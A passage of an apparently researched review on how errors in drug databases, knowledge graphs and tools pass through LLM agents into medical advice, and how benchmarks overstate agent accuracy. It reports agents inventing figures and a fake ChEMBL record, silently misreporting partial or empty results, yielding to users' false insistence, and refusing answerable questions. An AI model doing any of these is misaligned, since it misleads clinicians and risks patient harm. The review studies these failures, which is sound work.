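Language models often create false records when they build a graph without human review. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three models to extract triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Experts checked 1,888 triples from the 2024 edition and found 859 (45%) wrong.

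| Type of error | Number | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 500 | 58.2% | The source passage contradicts the triple or doesn't support it |
| Entity | 181 | 21.1% | The triple names the wrong thing, or one that is too broad or narrow |
| Imprecise relation | 93 | 10.8% | The verb is close to the intended meaning but not right |
| Lost condition | 57 | 6.6% | A fact true only for some patients appears as true for all |
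| Reversed direction | 28 | 3.3% | The two ends of the triple are the wrong way round |

The error rate among all the extracted triples was probably higher. Hu and colleagues stratified their sample by drawing separately from different groups of triples. After correcting for this, they estimate that only 47.6% of the triples in the group that best fitted the graph's format were correct, and a smaller share in the other groups. These figures describe newly extracted triples, so they don't apply to Hetionet or PrimeKG, which take most of their drug facts from existing databases.

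Lost conditions are a small group of errors, but they can be dangerous. The guidelines advise caution with diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) for patients with high uric acid, but contraindicate them for patients with gout, a painful joint disease that high uric acid can cause. A triple in the graph links high uric acid to diuretics with the relation "use with caution". Read alone, it appears to cover everyone with high uric acid, including patients with gout, who shouldn't take diuretics. In the published example, the system also retrieved the guideline passage, which contained the distinction.

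Agreement between the three extracting models didn't rule out errors, since all three produced the same 82 of the 859 wrong triples. Factual errors made up 40% of those 82, compared with 65% of the errors that only one model made, so the shared errors were more often subtle ones about the verb, the entity or the condition.

Hu and colleagues gave each triple a quality score:

quality = 0.3 × (fit with the graph's format) + 0.7 × (strength of evidence)

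The evidence part of the score depends on how many models extracted the triple, how many passages support it and whether a person has approved it. Triples scoring at least 0.85 get the label "core", those from 0.70 to 0.85 "extended", and the rest "exploratory". The system uses the score to rank search results. It also puts the labels in the prompt, with instructions to rely on core triples and to treat exploratory ones as unconfirmed.

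On 301 questions, ranking by quality lowered the share of answers that left out the required fact from 8.3% to 5.0%. Adding quality labels to the prompt lowered the share that contradicted the guidelines from 4.7% to 2.7%, or from about 14 answers to 8. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and omissions didn't improve (5.3%), so the study doesn't establish that quality labels improve answers.

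The evaluation was also a weak test of the labels. The team wrote the questions from facts already in the graph, and clinicians reviewed them, so few questions probably depended on rejecting a false triple. One model, GLM-4-Plus, helped extract the triples, wrote the answers and judged them. Two clinicians rated the full system above the same model without retrieval (4.68 against 4.21 out of 5), but they didn't rate a version of the system without labels. For a stronger test, researchers could write questions for which the search returns one of the 859 known errors, then compare answers with and without that error's label.

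### Outdated records

A record that was correct when written can also be out of date by the time an agent retrieves it. If the agent finds only the old version, the model can correct it only from memory, which is least reliable for recent changes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current guidelines and found that accuracy was lower for more recent ones. The models' training cutoffs didn't fully explain the decline.

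Giving the model the new version solves only part of the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the current recommendation. Another model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included everything important about it.

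| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised nearly every change but fully applied fewer than four in five. Many of the incomplete answers were still acceptable, because the strictest measure counts even minor omissions as failures. The middle column is a better guide to safety, and it implies that even this model gave a clinically wrong answer about 8% of the time with the new guidance in its prompt. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

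Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and mixed old and new advice in 4.5%. It kept old content most often when the update changed how strong or certain a recommendation was (10.7%), and least often when the update added something new (3.0%). For example, a drug label might change its advice for a disease from "avoid" to "contraindicated". Only the strength of the advice changes, so a model can easily repeat the old wording.

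Instructions to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% and mixtures of old and new information to 2.7%, but the share of answers that fully applied the change hardly moved, at 59.3%. A tool could avoid some of this mixing by returning the old version only for questions about past versions.

### Conflicting records

An agent can also retrieve two records that disagree, or one that contradicts what the doctor has just said. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with such conflicts, none of them medical. Each model could call tools and talk to a simulated user.

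The tasks cover three types of conflict. In the first, the user makes a false claim, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for the import tariff based on it. In the second, a shop customer gives an email address that matches an account but a name that doesn't. In the third, a personal assistant finds both a current record and an expired one. To succeed, the model has to point out the conflict and avoid acting on the wrong information.

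| Model | False statement by the user | Mismatched identity | Current and expired records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40.8% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |

No model was reliable on all three types of task. Each type has only 71 to 93 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Gemini's 7.0% and 79.7% is far too large to be chance. A developer can't assume that a model that detects an expired record will also correct a user's mistake.

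Some models gave up a correct conclusion under pressure from the user. In one task, the database marked a phone number as no longer in use, but GPT-5.1 and other models eventually used it because the user kept insisting. In questions about the birthplaces of historical figures, models began to reason correctly only when the user became less sure of the wrong answer, which suggests that they had the right fact all along.

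A doctor who insists that an old dose limit still applies could have the same effect on a medical agent. This inference comes from a test about shops and phone numbers, and models may be more careful about drugs. The test also used some of the smaller and older commercial models. Developers should still test this case directly, because a drug lookup should help most when a confident doctor has an outdated belief.

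### Irrelevant records

Retrieving more facts can make an answer worse even when all of them are true. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, built three graphs from research abstracts, covering type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, and the two diseases together. Seven models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions with no graph, with each graph, and with combinations of graphs. The researchers wrote the first set of 100 questions from the joint graph and the second of 110 from facts that the two single-disease graphs shared.

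The table gives average accuracy across the seven models.

| Graphs searched | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 52.9% |
| Diabetes | 80.1% | 50.6% |
| Alzheimer's | 83.1% | 55.7% |
| Diabetes and Alzheimer's | 81.7% | 52.7% |
| Joint graph | 82.1% | 48.0% |
| All three | 82.4% | 51.9% |

Only the Alzheimer's graph raised average accuracy, and only on the second set. Its effect varied widely between models. It raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy from 79% to 88% on the first set and from 46% to 56% on the second, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 83% to 66% on the first and from 61% to 56% on the second. Adding the other two graphs to the Alzheimer's graph usually made little difference or lowered accuracy.

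Anuyah and colleagues conclude that the graph's subject has to match the question, but their results suggest that a match isn't enough. The first set of questions came from the joint graph, so the graph contained the answers, yet searching it lowered accuracy for five of the seven models. The search probably returned related facts that made wrong options look plausible. The models may also have known the material already, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% and 99% on these questions with no graph.

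Some of the published drops in score look worse than they were. With the diabetes graph, Llama 3.3 70B's macro-F1, which gives each answer letter equal weight, fell from 0.96 to 0.71, but its accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. A few stray answers under a rarely used letter can lower the whole macro-F1 score.

Retrieving everything about ciprofloxacin is a mistake when the doctor asked about one disease. In a related result, Rayeed and colleagues found that label excerpts that didn't contain the answer lowered accuracy on contraindications. An agent should add a source to fill a known gap, such as Hetionet's lack of contraindications, and check that the answers improve.

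### Missing records and faulty tools

An empty search result can have several causes, as the comparison of interaction databases showed, and the agent often can't tell which. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to empty results, using commercial data services rather than medical ones. One service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", without an error message. TxAgent's search for "AV block", described earlier, could fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) describes the same problem in patient records, where one badly formed search term can return an empty result and derail otherwise correct reasoning.

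Li and colleagues ran twelve models through tasks like this, and 94 runs ended with a misleading empty result.

| What the model did | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Told the user that nothing existed | 41% |
| Told the user so without any caution | 28% |
| Invented a figure | 12% |
| Tried a different search term | 12% |
| Found the missing data | 0% |

The cases in the second row are also counted in the first. Most answers included some caution, which is better than a flat false statement, but the user still has to discover what went wrong. The retries failed because the models tried synonyms without a list of the accepted terms. When Li and colleagues put that list in the tool's formal description, failures on the worst search field dropped from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. A drug tool could list its accepted disease names in the same way.

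Partial results are harder to notice than empty ones. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biomedical sources in ToolUniverse, the collection that TxAgent uses. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or misleading and nothing alerted the agent. Missing data or fields were most common. For example, a service might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not report these silent ones.

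The audit looked for failures the documentation already suggested, so the figure of 91 doesn't measure how often ordinary calls go wrong. The 15 sources include ClinicalTrials.gov and several gene databases, but not openFDA or DrugBank.

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated patient-record system whose tools returned old data, incomplete data, another patient's data or conflicting sources, or failed to respond. Depending on the model, 32% to 68% of runs with a fault failed on tasks that the same model could complete with working tools. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored highest with working tools, at 87.8%, but fell to 44.8% with faulty ones.

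Instructions on how to recover from faults gave mixed results. Ministral-3-8B rose from 49.0% to 59.9%, but Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% to 51.2% and GPT-OSS-20B from 70.0% to 69.4%. These are all small models, and larger ones may recover more often. The researchers also chose how often faults occurred, so the failure rates don't predict how often an agent would fail in a hospital whose tools mostly work.

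Some recovery attempts created new errors. When a request to add a record timed out, the software had sometimes already saved the record. With Qwen3-8B, automatically repeating the request created a duplicate in 51 of 60 such tests. If the record were a medication order, the patient could receive the drug twice.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that agents' decisions to abstain depend on the wording of the search tool's refusal. A message such as "this database does not cover herbal products" may therefore prompt an agent to abstain more reliably than an empty list would.

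### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

A clinician can still catch the error before it reaches the patient. The clearest measurements of how often clinicians do this come from diagnosis rather than prescribing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

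| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that had a similar result. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made accuracy lower than it was with no advice. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because a tenfold rise in probability would require a starting accuracy of 10% or less.

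*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, also found that trainees at the higher of two training levels had about 91% lower odds of over-relying on the AI. The study had only 20 trainees, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

A false contraindication may be easier to catch than a wrong mammogram rating, because a pharmacist who doubts it can check the drug's label, while a radiologist has no document that settles the rating. But if the agent misses an interaction, its answer may contain nothing for the pharmacist to check. According to the same education paper, explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A fluent explanation of a path through Hetionet might increase trust in the same way.

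Trials in working clinics are more reassuring, though they measured different things. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison can't show what they did on the few occasions when the chatbot was wrong.

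In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial that randomized groups of participants, clinicians often departed from the system's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to its most serious alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts rated 42 outputs (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions clinically justified, so ignoring good advice may have been a bigger problem there than accepting bad advice. These totals don't show how often clinicians followed those 42 outputs.

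### Multiplying the errors

The pieces can be put together for one kind of mistake, a missed drug interaction. Suppose that 1,000 patients each receive two drugs with a serious interaction, and that the following happens:

- The database lacks the interaction for 40% of the patients.
- The model treats 30% of those empty results as a sign that the drugs are safe.
- The clinician notices the danger in 30% of those cases, and misses it in 70%.

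The number of interactions that get past all three steps is

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 84

Halving any one of the three failure rates would halve the total, so which step matters most depends on how much each rate can vary. The next table changes one rate at a time and keeps the other two at their starting values.

| Step | Low and high rates | Where the rates come from | Missed interactions |
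|---|---|---|---|
| Record is missing | 9% to 41% | Multum and DrugBank's 2014 release, on critical interactions | 19 to 86 |
| Model treats the empty result as safe | 28% to 100% | Unhedged answers in Li and colleagues' test; the Korean contraindication system | 78 to 280 |
| Clinician misses the danger | 55% to 80% | Very experienced and inexperienced radiologists | 66 to 96 |

Under these assumptions, the model's handling of an empty result matters most. A system that always treats an empty result as safe would miss 280 interactions, even with the same database and clinicians. Developers can also change this step directly, whereas making clinicians more vigilant is much harder. Better coverage matters second most and could reduce missed interactions from 84 to 19.

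The rates come from very different settings, including business searches and mammograms, which may be poor guides to prescribing, so the ranking is more useful than the totals. The three failures are also unlikely to be independent. An interaction missing from a database is often obscure, so the model and the doctor are less likely to know about it, and the true total could be higher. For a well-known interaction, the model might give the warning from memory even if the database returns nothing.

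The calculation also assumes that the agent always gives a warning when it finds a record. Any warnings it fails to give at this step would add to the 84. *RxSafeBench* (2025), a test based on simulated consultations, found that models struggled to account for contraindications and interactions, especially when the conversation only implied the risk. For example, a patient might mention drooping eyelids and a neurology clinic without naming myasthenia gravis.

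Finally, lowering the second rate by warning about every empty result would add to the excessive warnings described earlier. An agent could instead warn about empty results only for high-risk drugs.

### What is known about harm to patients

The 84 cases are missed chances to prevent harm, not injuries. Many patients who take an interacting pair of drugs come to no harm, and others have blood tests that catch the problem early. Estimating the number of injuries would require knowing the risk from each pair. The calculation also leaves out any harm from false warnings.

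The experiments with false, outdated and conflicting records used written questions or simulated users, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The same limit applies to most of the agent studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed. Zhan and colleagues similarly note that their "unsafe" outcomes are forbidden changes to a simulated record, not a rate of clinical injury. The claim that a bad database record will injure patients through an agent is therefore still an inference. It is reasonable because each step from record to injury has some evidence, but that evidence comes from separate experiments on different tasks.

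The primary-care trial gives more direct evidence about patient care because it measured prescribing. It found no clear difference between clinics with and without the system. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 0.86 times as high with the system (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), and the odds of incorrect malaria prescribing were 0.76 times as high (0.17 to 3.43). These intervals are wide enough to include a large benefit or a serious harm, so the result isn't evidence of safety. The trial also tested the system as a whole, so it can't show what happened when a particular drug fact was wrong. To find that out, a hospital would have to log each record its agent retrieved, the advice that followed, the doctor's order and the patient's outcome, and then trace errors in the records through to the outcome.

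## Checking sources, verifying answers and declining to answer

If an agent shows where each claim came from, the doctor can catch a bad record. Some medical systems also use software to check answers against a knowledge graph, or can decline to answer when the evidence is thin. The published scores probably overstate how well these safeguards work, because the tests often take their correct answers from the same databases that the agents search.

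### A source for every claim

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, describe an agent designed around provenance. DrugClaw can query 57 drug-data tools, which cover openFDA labels, FAERS, DrugBank, DrugCentral, SIDER and other sources. Its more thorough version, called graph mode, works like this:

1. A planner splits up the question and picks tools, using a list of which ones are currently working.
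2. Software converts drug names to standard ones, so that "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" lead to the same records.
3. A model writes a short program for each lookup and runs it in a restricted environment. If the program fails, the software runs a plain search instead.
4. The software links the retrieved records to the claims they support, then ranks them by relevance and by the authority of the source.
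5. A model writes the answer and a list of evidence. Each item gives the source, the place in the source, a quoted snippet, the claim it supports and a confidence score.
6. A model rates the evidence from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, DrugClaw runs a second round. If that also falls short, it searches the web and then either answers or declines.

In the last step, GPT-5-mini, the small OpenAI model that also writes the answer, gives a single rating based on five questions, such as whether every number in the answer traces back to a record and whether the records contradict each other. A rating of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the cutoff.

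DrugClaw also has a linear mode, which makes one pass through 19 of the tools and skips the rating. This mode answers "I don't know" if the lookups return nothing. A typical question takes 14 seconds and costs about 1 cent in linear mode, compared with 46 seconds and 2.5 cents in graph mode.

Checking the sources an agent cites can expose invented facts. In one test question, Wang and colleagues asked what ChEMBL records about the heart drug amiodarone acting on EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers. ChEMBL has no such record, but Biomni, a general biomedical agent from Stanford, gave a plausible measurement with a ChEMBL record number that doesn't exist. A program could have caught this by looking up the number.

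Errors are harder to detect automatically when the cited source exists. DrugClaw's format requires the model to supply a quotation, but the quotation may not support the claim, and the database may have copied the fact wrongly. PrimeKG's edges don't name a source document, so a checker can't use them to find the document a fact came from.

### Checking claims against a graph

A citation leaves the checking to the doctor. Software can do some of it first.

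Zitnik Lab's *KGARevion* describes an agent that checks facts before answering. A language model first writes triples that seem relevant to the question, using only what it learned in training. A fine-tuned version of the model then judges whether each triple is correct. The agent tries to correct any that fail, then bases its answer on the triples that pass.

Biomedical graphs are often incomplete, so rejecting every triple without a matching edge would discard true facts. The researchers instead trained the checking model to predict which edges belong in the graph, and gave it a numerical summary of how each drug, gene or disease connects to the rest. The model can then accept a true fact that the graph lacks, but it can also accept a false one that resembles the true ones. For example, bisoprolol, carvedilol and metoprolol all treat heart failure, so the model might accept the same claim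 about another beta-blocker, although the benefit doesn't extend to the whole class.

Zitnik Lab reports that KGARevion improved accuracy by more than 5.2% on existing medical question sets and by 10.4% on three sets the team made. These figures measure the accuracy of final answers, not how often the checker passes a false triple, an error that matters more when the triple is a contraindication.

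Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a checker for finished answers, called FAITH. GPT-4o breaks the answer into claims, each in the form of a triple. Software matches the names to entries in UMLS, a system that links more than 200 medical vocabularies and contains over 23 million relations. It then finds the shortest path between the two ends of each claim and scores it:

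claim score = S / (Σ e^(100 × PR) / u + 1 / u_last)

S is the average similarity in meaning between the claim's verb and the verbs along the path. The sum has one term for each node between the path's two ends. PR is the node's PageRank, a measure of how well connected it is. u is higher when a verb on the path and the claim's verb tend to occur together in the graph.

In an invented example, S is 0.9 and every u is 0.8. A direct edge scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A path through one obscure node (PageRank near 0) scores 0.36, and a path through a very busy node (PageRank 0.01) scores 0.19. The formula therefore lowers the score of paths through busy nodes, much as the degree-weighted path count does. Its weak point is S, because language software often places opposites close together when they occur in similar sentences. A false claim that a drug treats a disease might still score well against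 an edge recording a contraindication.

Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with FAITH's scores. That was the best result of the automatic methods tested, but FAITH's scores account for only about half of the variation in the clinicians' ratings. Zhou and colleagues also asked the clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH found 59% of these claims, and 65% of the claims it picked out were ones the clinicians had marked. This makes it useful as a second check, but a clean result is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

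If the graph lacks the drug or disease in a claim, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. An answer with four correct claims about old drugs and one false claim about a new drug could then get a high score based on the first four, so a tool should at least show the doctor which claims it couldn't check. If the graph has both the drug and the disease but no edge between them, FAITH has to use a longer path, and a true claim gets a low score.

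FAITH performed worse when Zhou and colleagues added 20% random edges to the graph, and also when they deleted 20% of the nodes. A checker could use Hu and colleagues' quality labels, described earlier, to identify less trustworthy triples.

FAITH's score for a whole answer is the average of its claims' scores, which is suitable for comparing models. For a treatment decision, the lowest claim score is more useful, because one false statement about a dose can harm a patient even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

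### When to decline

An agent that declines can't give a wrong answer, but the doctor still has the question. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. An agent with a probability p of being right should answer if

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A question about a potentially fatal interaction needs a higher confidence cutoff than one about a tablet's manufacturer, so a single cutoff will be too cautious for some questions and too lax for others.

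The cutoff also works only if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct. Zhou and colleagues used FAITH to withhold GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers to medical exam questions, leaving between 5% and 50% of the questions unanswered. The remaining answers were more accurate, and the improvement was larger than when they used GPT-4o's own uncertainty to choose which answers to withhold.

DrugClaw can search the web so that it declines fewer questions. Graph mode used web search on 24% of the test questions and answered 68% of those, compared with 46% of the rest. However, by the team's own measure, 62% of the citations on these questions matched the reference answer or its source, compared with 88% elsewhere. The gap is partly because these were the hardest questions, but a doctor might still prefer "I don't know" to an answer with weaker support.

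A refusal is also more useful when it names the source that lacks the information. In the amiodarone example, DrugClaw answered only "I don't know." The reference answer was that ChEMBL reports no activity of amiodarone against EGFR, so a doctor reading it could try another source.

### DrugClaw's results on DrugAudit

Wang and colleagues tested DrugClaw on DrugAudit, a set of 3,772 questions they created from eight databases. For each question, they chose a drug, queried one of DrugClaw's own live tools, and kept the result as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote a question to fit that answer. A language model scored DrugClaw's answers, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

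| System | Judged correctness | Questions declined | Judged refusals that matched a "no data" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.685 | 48.3% | 96.6% |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.656 | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| DeepEvidence | 0.461 | 37.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 0.401 | 54.5% | 4.9% |
| Biomni | 0.356 | 49.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 0.268 | 74.3% | 5.1% |
| ToolUniverse | 0.146 | 87.9% | 4.3% |

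DeepEvidence is an agent that alternates between searching and citing. ToolUniverse is the tool collection behind TxAgent, used here without TxAgent's trained model. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, so the differences between them come from their tools and workflows. GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026.

DrugClaw's apparently large lead depends on which answers received a readable verdict from the judging model. The main judge's verdicts were unreadable for 47% of graph mode's answers and 30% of linear mode's, and the correctness score excludes all of these answers. With a second judging model, the figures were 50% and 35%. The main judge returned unreadable verdicts for hardly any of the rivals' answers.

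The refusal counts suggest that mistaken refusals account for many of the unreadable verdicts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to graph mode's long answers containing many claims. Graph mode declined about 1,820 questions, but "no data" is the correct answer to only 917, so it must have declined at least 900 questions that had an answer. Under the judge's instructions, each of those refusals counts as wrong, yet almost 97% of the refusals with a readable verdict counted as correct. At least 870 of the mistaken refusals must therefore be among the roughly 1,770 answers that the team dropped.

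The next table shows how the correctness score changes when these answers are included. The middle column adds back only the mistaken refusals that the arithmetic implies, and the last column counts every unreadable verdict as a wrong answer.

| System | Unreadable verdicts dropped | Mistaken refusals counted as wrong | All unreadable verdicts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
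| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5, no tools | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column is too harsh, since some of the dropped answers were surely right. The middle column is probably more accurate. There, linear mode still has a moderate lead, and graph mode is about level with DeepEvidence.

Wang and colleagues' claim about refusals has the same flaw. They conclude that 91% to 97% of DrugClaw's refusals were on questions with no data, but they counted only refusals with a readable verdict. Among all refusals, the share is at most 59% in linear mode and 50% in graph mode.

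The rivals' very low figures in the last column of the results table are also suspicious. ToolUniverse answered only about 460 questions, so it must have declined at least 460 of the 917 questions that had no data. The judge accepted no more than about 140 of ToolUniverse's refusals, so it rejected more than 300 on questions where the correct answer was that no data existed. Yet it accepted DrugClaw's bare "I don't know" about amiodarone. The judge was instructed to give credit for declining "on the same grounds" as the reference answer, and may have applied that rule unevenly.

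### Scoring the citations

The paper's main result is a composite score called the Evidence Index, in which correctness counts for 40% and citations for the other 60%. That weighting favors DrugClaw, because the same team designed the agent to produce the kind of citation that scores well on the index. Labels and FAERS get full marks as sources, DrugBank gets 0.7, and DrugCentral and SIDER get 0.5.

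The index reasonably favors a drug label over a copy of it, but it mostly measures which source an answer names. GPT-5-mini, which had no tools and so couldn't open any database, scored 0.817 for citing primary sources, the highest score among the systems compared with DrugClaw. It had learned which sources sound right. The measure of "faithfulness" is not much stricter. A citation passes if it comes from the right kind of source or if its snippet shares two words with the reference answer, so a link to the wrong drug's label could pass.

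One of the rules is also wrong about where SIDER's data come from. The index accepts FAERS as a more authoritative origin for facts in SIDER, but SIDER's side effects come from package inserts, and a FAERS report can't confirm what an insert lists. DrugClaw cited FAERS 962 times on the SIDER questions.

Wang and colleagues tested some other versions of the scoring. Graph mode's lead over GPT-5 without tools shrank from 11.9 points to 8.7 when all sources had equal weight, and to 10.8 without the rule about origins. These comparisons still leave out the unreadable verdicts. If those verdicts are counted as wrong, graph mode's index falls from 0.632 to 0.504, just below the 0.513 of GPT-5 without tools, while linear mode stays ahead of GPT-5 at 0.548.

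DrugClaw's advantage also varies a lot with the type of question.

| Type of question | Number | Better DrugClaw mode | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data exist | 917 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| A specific value, such as a count of reports | 688 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Yes or no, with a citation | 918 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Indications that several sources share | 115 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| A chain from drug to target to disease | 50 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

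DrugClaw does best at reading a value from a record, or at declining to answer when there isn't one. GPT-5, answering from memory, did better on questions about shared indications, which are the closest to choosing a treatment. DrugClaw led by 1.8 and 2.9 points on two broader tests, made up of drug questions from a US medical licensing exam set and from PubMedQA, but those leads could easily be chance.

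### When the tool and the answer key share a database

DrugAudit's reference answers come from the tools that DrugClaw uses. This is fine for some questions, such as how many FAERS reports of nausea there are for atenolol, a heart drug, because FAERS is the right authority on its own contents. The reference answer is 7,618, and DrugClaw answered 7,619, apparently because the count had changed during the day. DeepEvidence clearly made a mistake, because it answered 5,016,555, which is the count for all drugs together.

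The score can mislead people who read it as a measure of medical accuracy. If a database has an error, the agent's answer and the answer key both contain it, so the test counts the answer as correct. Missing data can cause the same problem. If the query used to create the key missed an existing record because of a name mismatch, the key lists "no data" as the correct answer. DrugClaw's lookup is likely to miss the record in the same way and get full marks, while another system that finds it elsewhere gets none.

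An example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a database answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Agent A always gives the database's answer. Agent B uses other sources and is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the database's.

| | True accuracy | Score when the database supplies the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 100% |
| Agent B | 95% | 86% |

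Agent B matches the key when both are right (0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%). It therefore scores 86%, which is 14 points below the less accurate agent.

Tests of interaction prediction often have this design. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine benchmarks for predicting drug–drug interactions, including its own, and six of them take their interactions from DrugBank. ColdDDI contains 1,900 drugs and 565,731 interacting pairs, or 31% of all possible pairs. The knowledge graph it supplies to models as evidence also comes from DrugBank.

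The benchmark's harmless pairs are a sample of the drug pairs that DrugBank doesn't list as interacting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these are "unlabeled rather than verified non-interactions". For example, a benchmark built from DrugBank's 2014 release could have included amlodipine and simvastatin as a harmless pair and marked a correct warning as wrong.

In ColdDDI's hardest test, neither drug in a pair appeared in the training data. A small language model with extra training found 89% to 93% of the interactions that a shared enzyme, transporter or target in the graph could explain, but only 40% to 62% of the others. The model may have learned some pharmacology. But some of DrugBank's category rules may reflect the same enzymes, so a model could score well by reconstructing those rules, whether or not the interactions occur in patients.

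Liang and colleagues also hid the shared enzyme or target from the models to test whether they used it. Several systems designed to use the graph hardly changed their predictions. Similarly, an agent can display a record next to its answer without having relied on it.

In *DDIAgents* (Shen, Fu and Liu, 2026), a planner distributes evidence, including known interactions from the training data, among several expert agents. In one of the paper's two datasets, DrugBank supplies both those interactions and the correct answers. The team held out newer drugs so that the agents couldn't look up the pair in question. When both drugs were new, the system chose the correct one of 86 interaction types 38% of the time, compared with 7% for a single language model. That is a real improvement in predicting DrugBank's entries. For one pair, pirfenidone and teriflunomide, the team also searched the medical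 literature and found support for the prediction. Checking a few hundred predictions this way would show how often those that match DrugBank are also supported by the literature.

### What an independent test would need

The most important requirement is an answer key from outside the agent's tools. Pharmacists could write it from current labels, trial reports and guidelines, without looking at DrugBank or any other database the agent searches. Two pharmacists should answer each question separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The researchers should publish how often the first two agreed.

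An agent that reads labels would still share a source with this key, but that is less of a concern because the label is the primary source for official warnings. Labels can be out of date or overcautious, so the pharmacists would also need the trials and guidelines.

The test questions should come from doctors' actual queries, because questions written to fit database rows leave out anything the database doesn't contain. The test should also include harmless drug pairs that someone has assessed. MediQ's separate category for assessed pairs with no known interaction would be a good source of candidates, provided that the agent can't search MediQ.

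Some test questions should target records that are wrong, missing or old. If the agent scores 95% overall but 20% on these, it is copying its sources without checking them. A random sample may contain too few bad records to reveal this.

Evaluations have to include every refusal and every answer that received an unreadable verdict. Researchers could report the percentages of all questions that the agent answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, with separate figures for questions that have no answer. When a judging model doesn't return a readable verdict, a person should read the answer.

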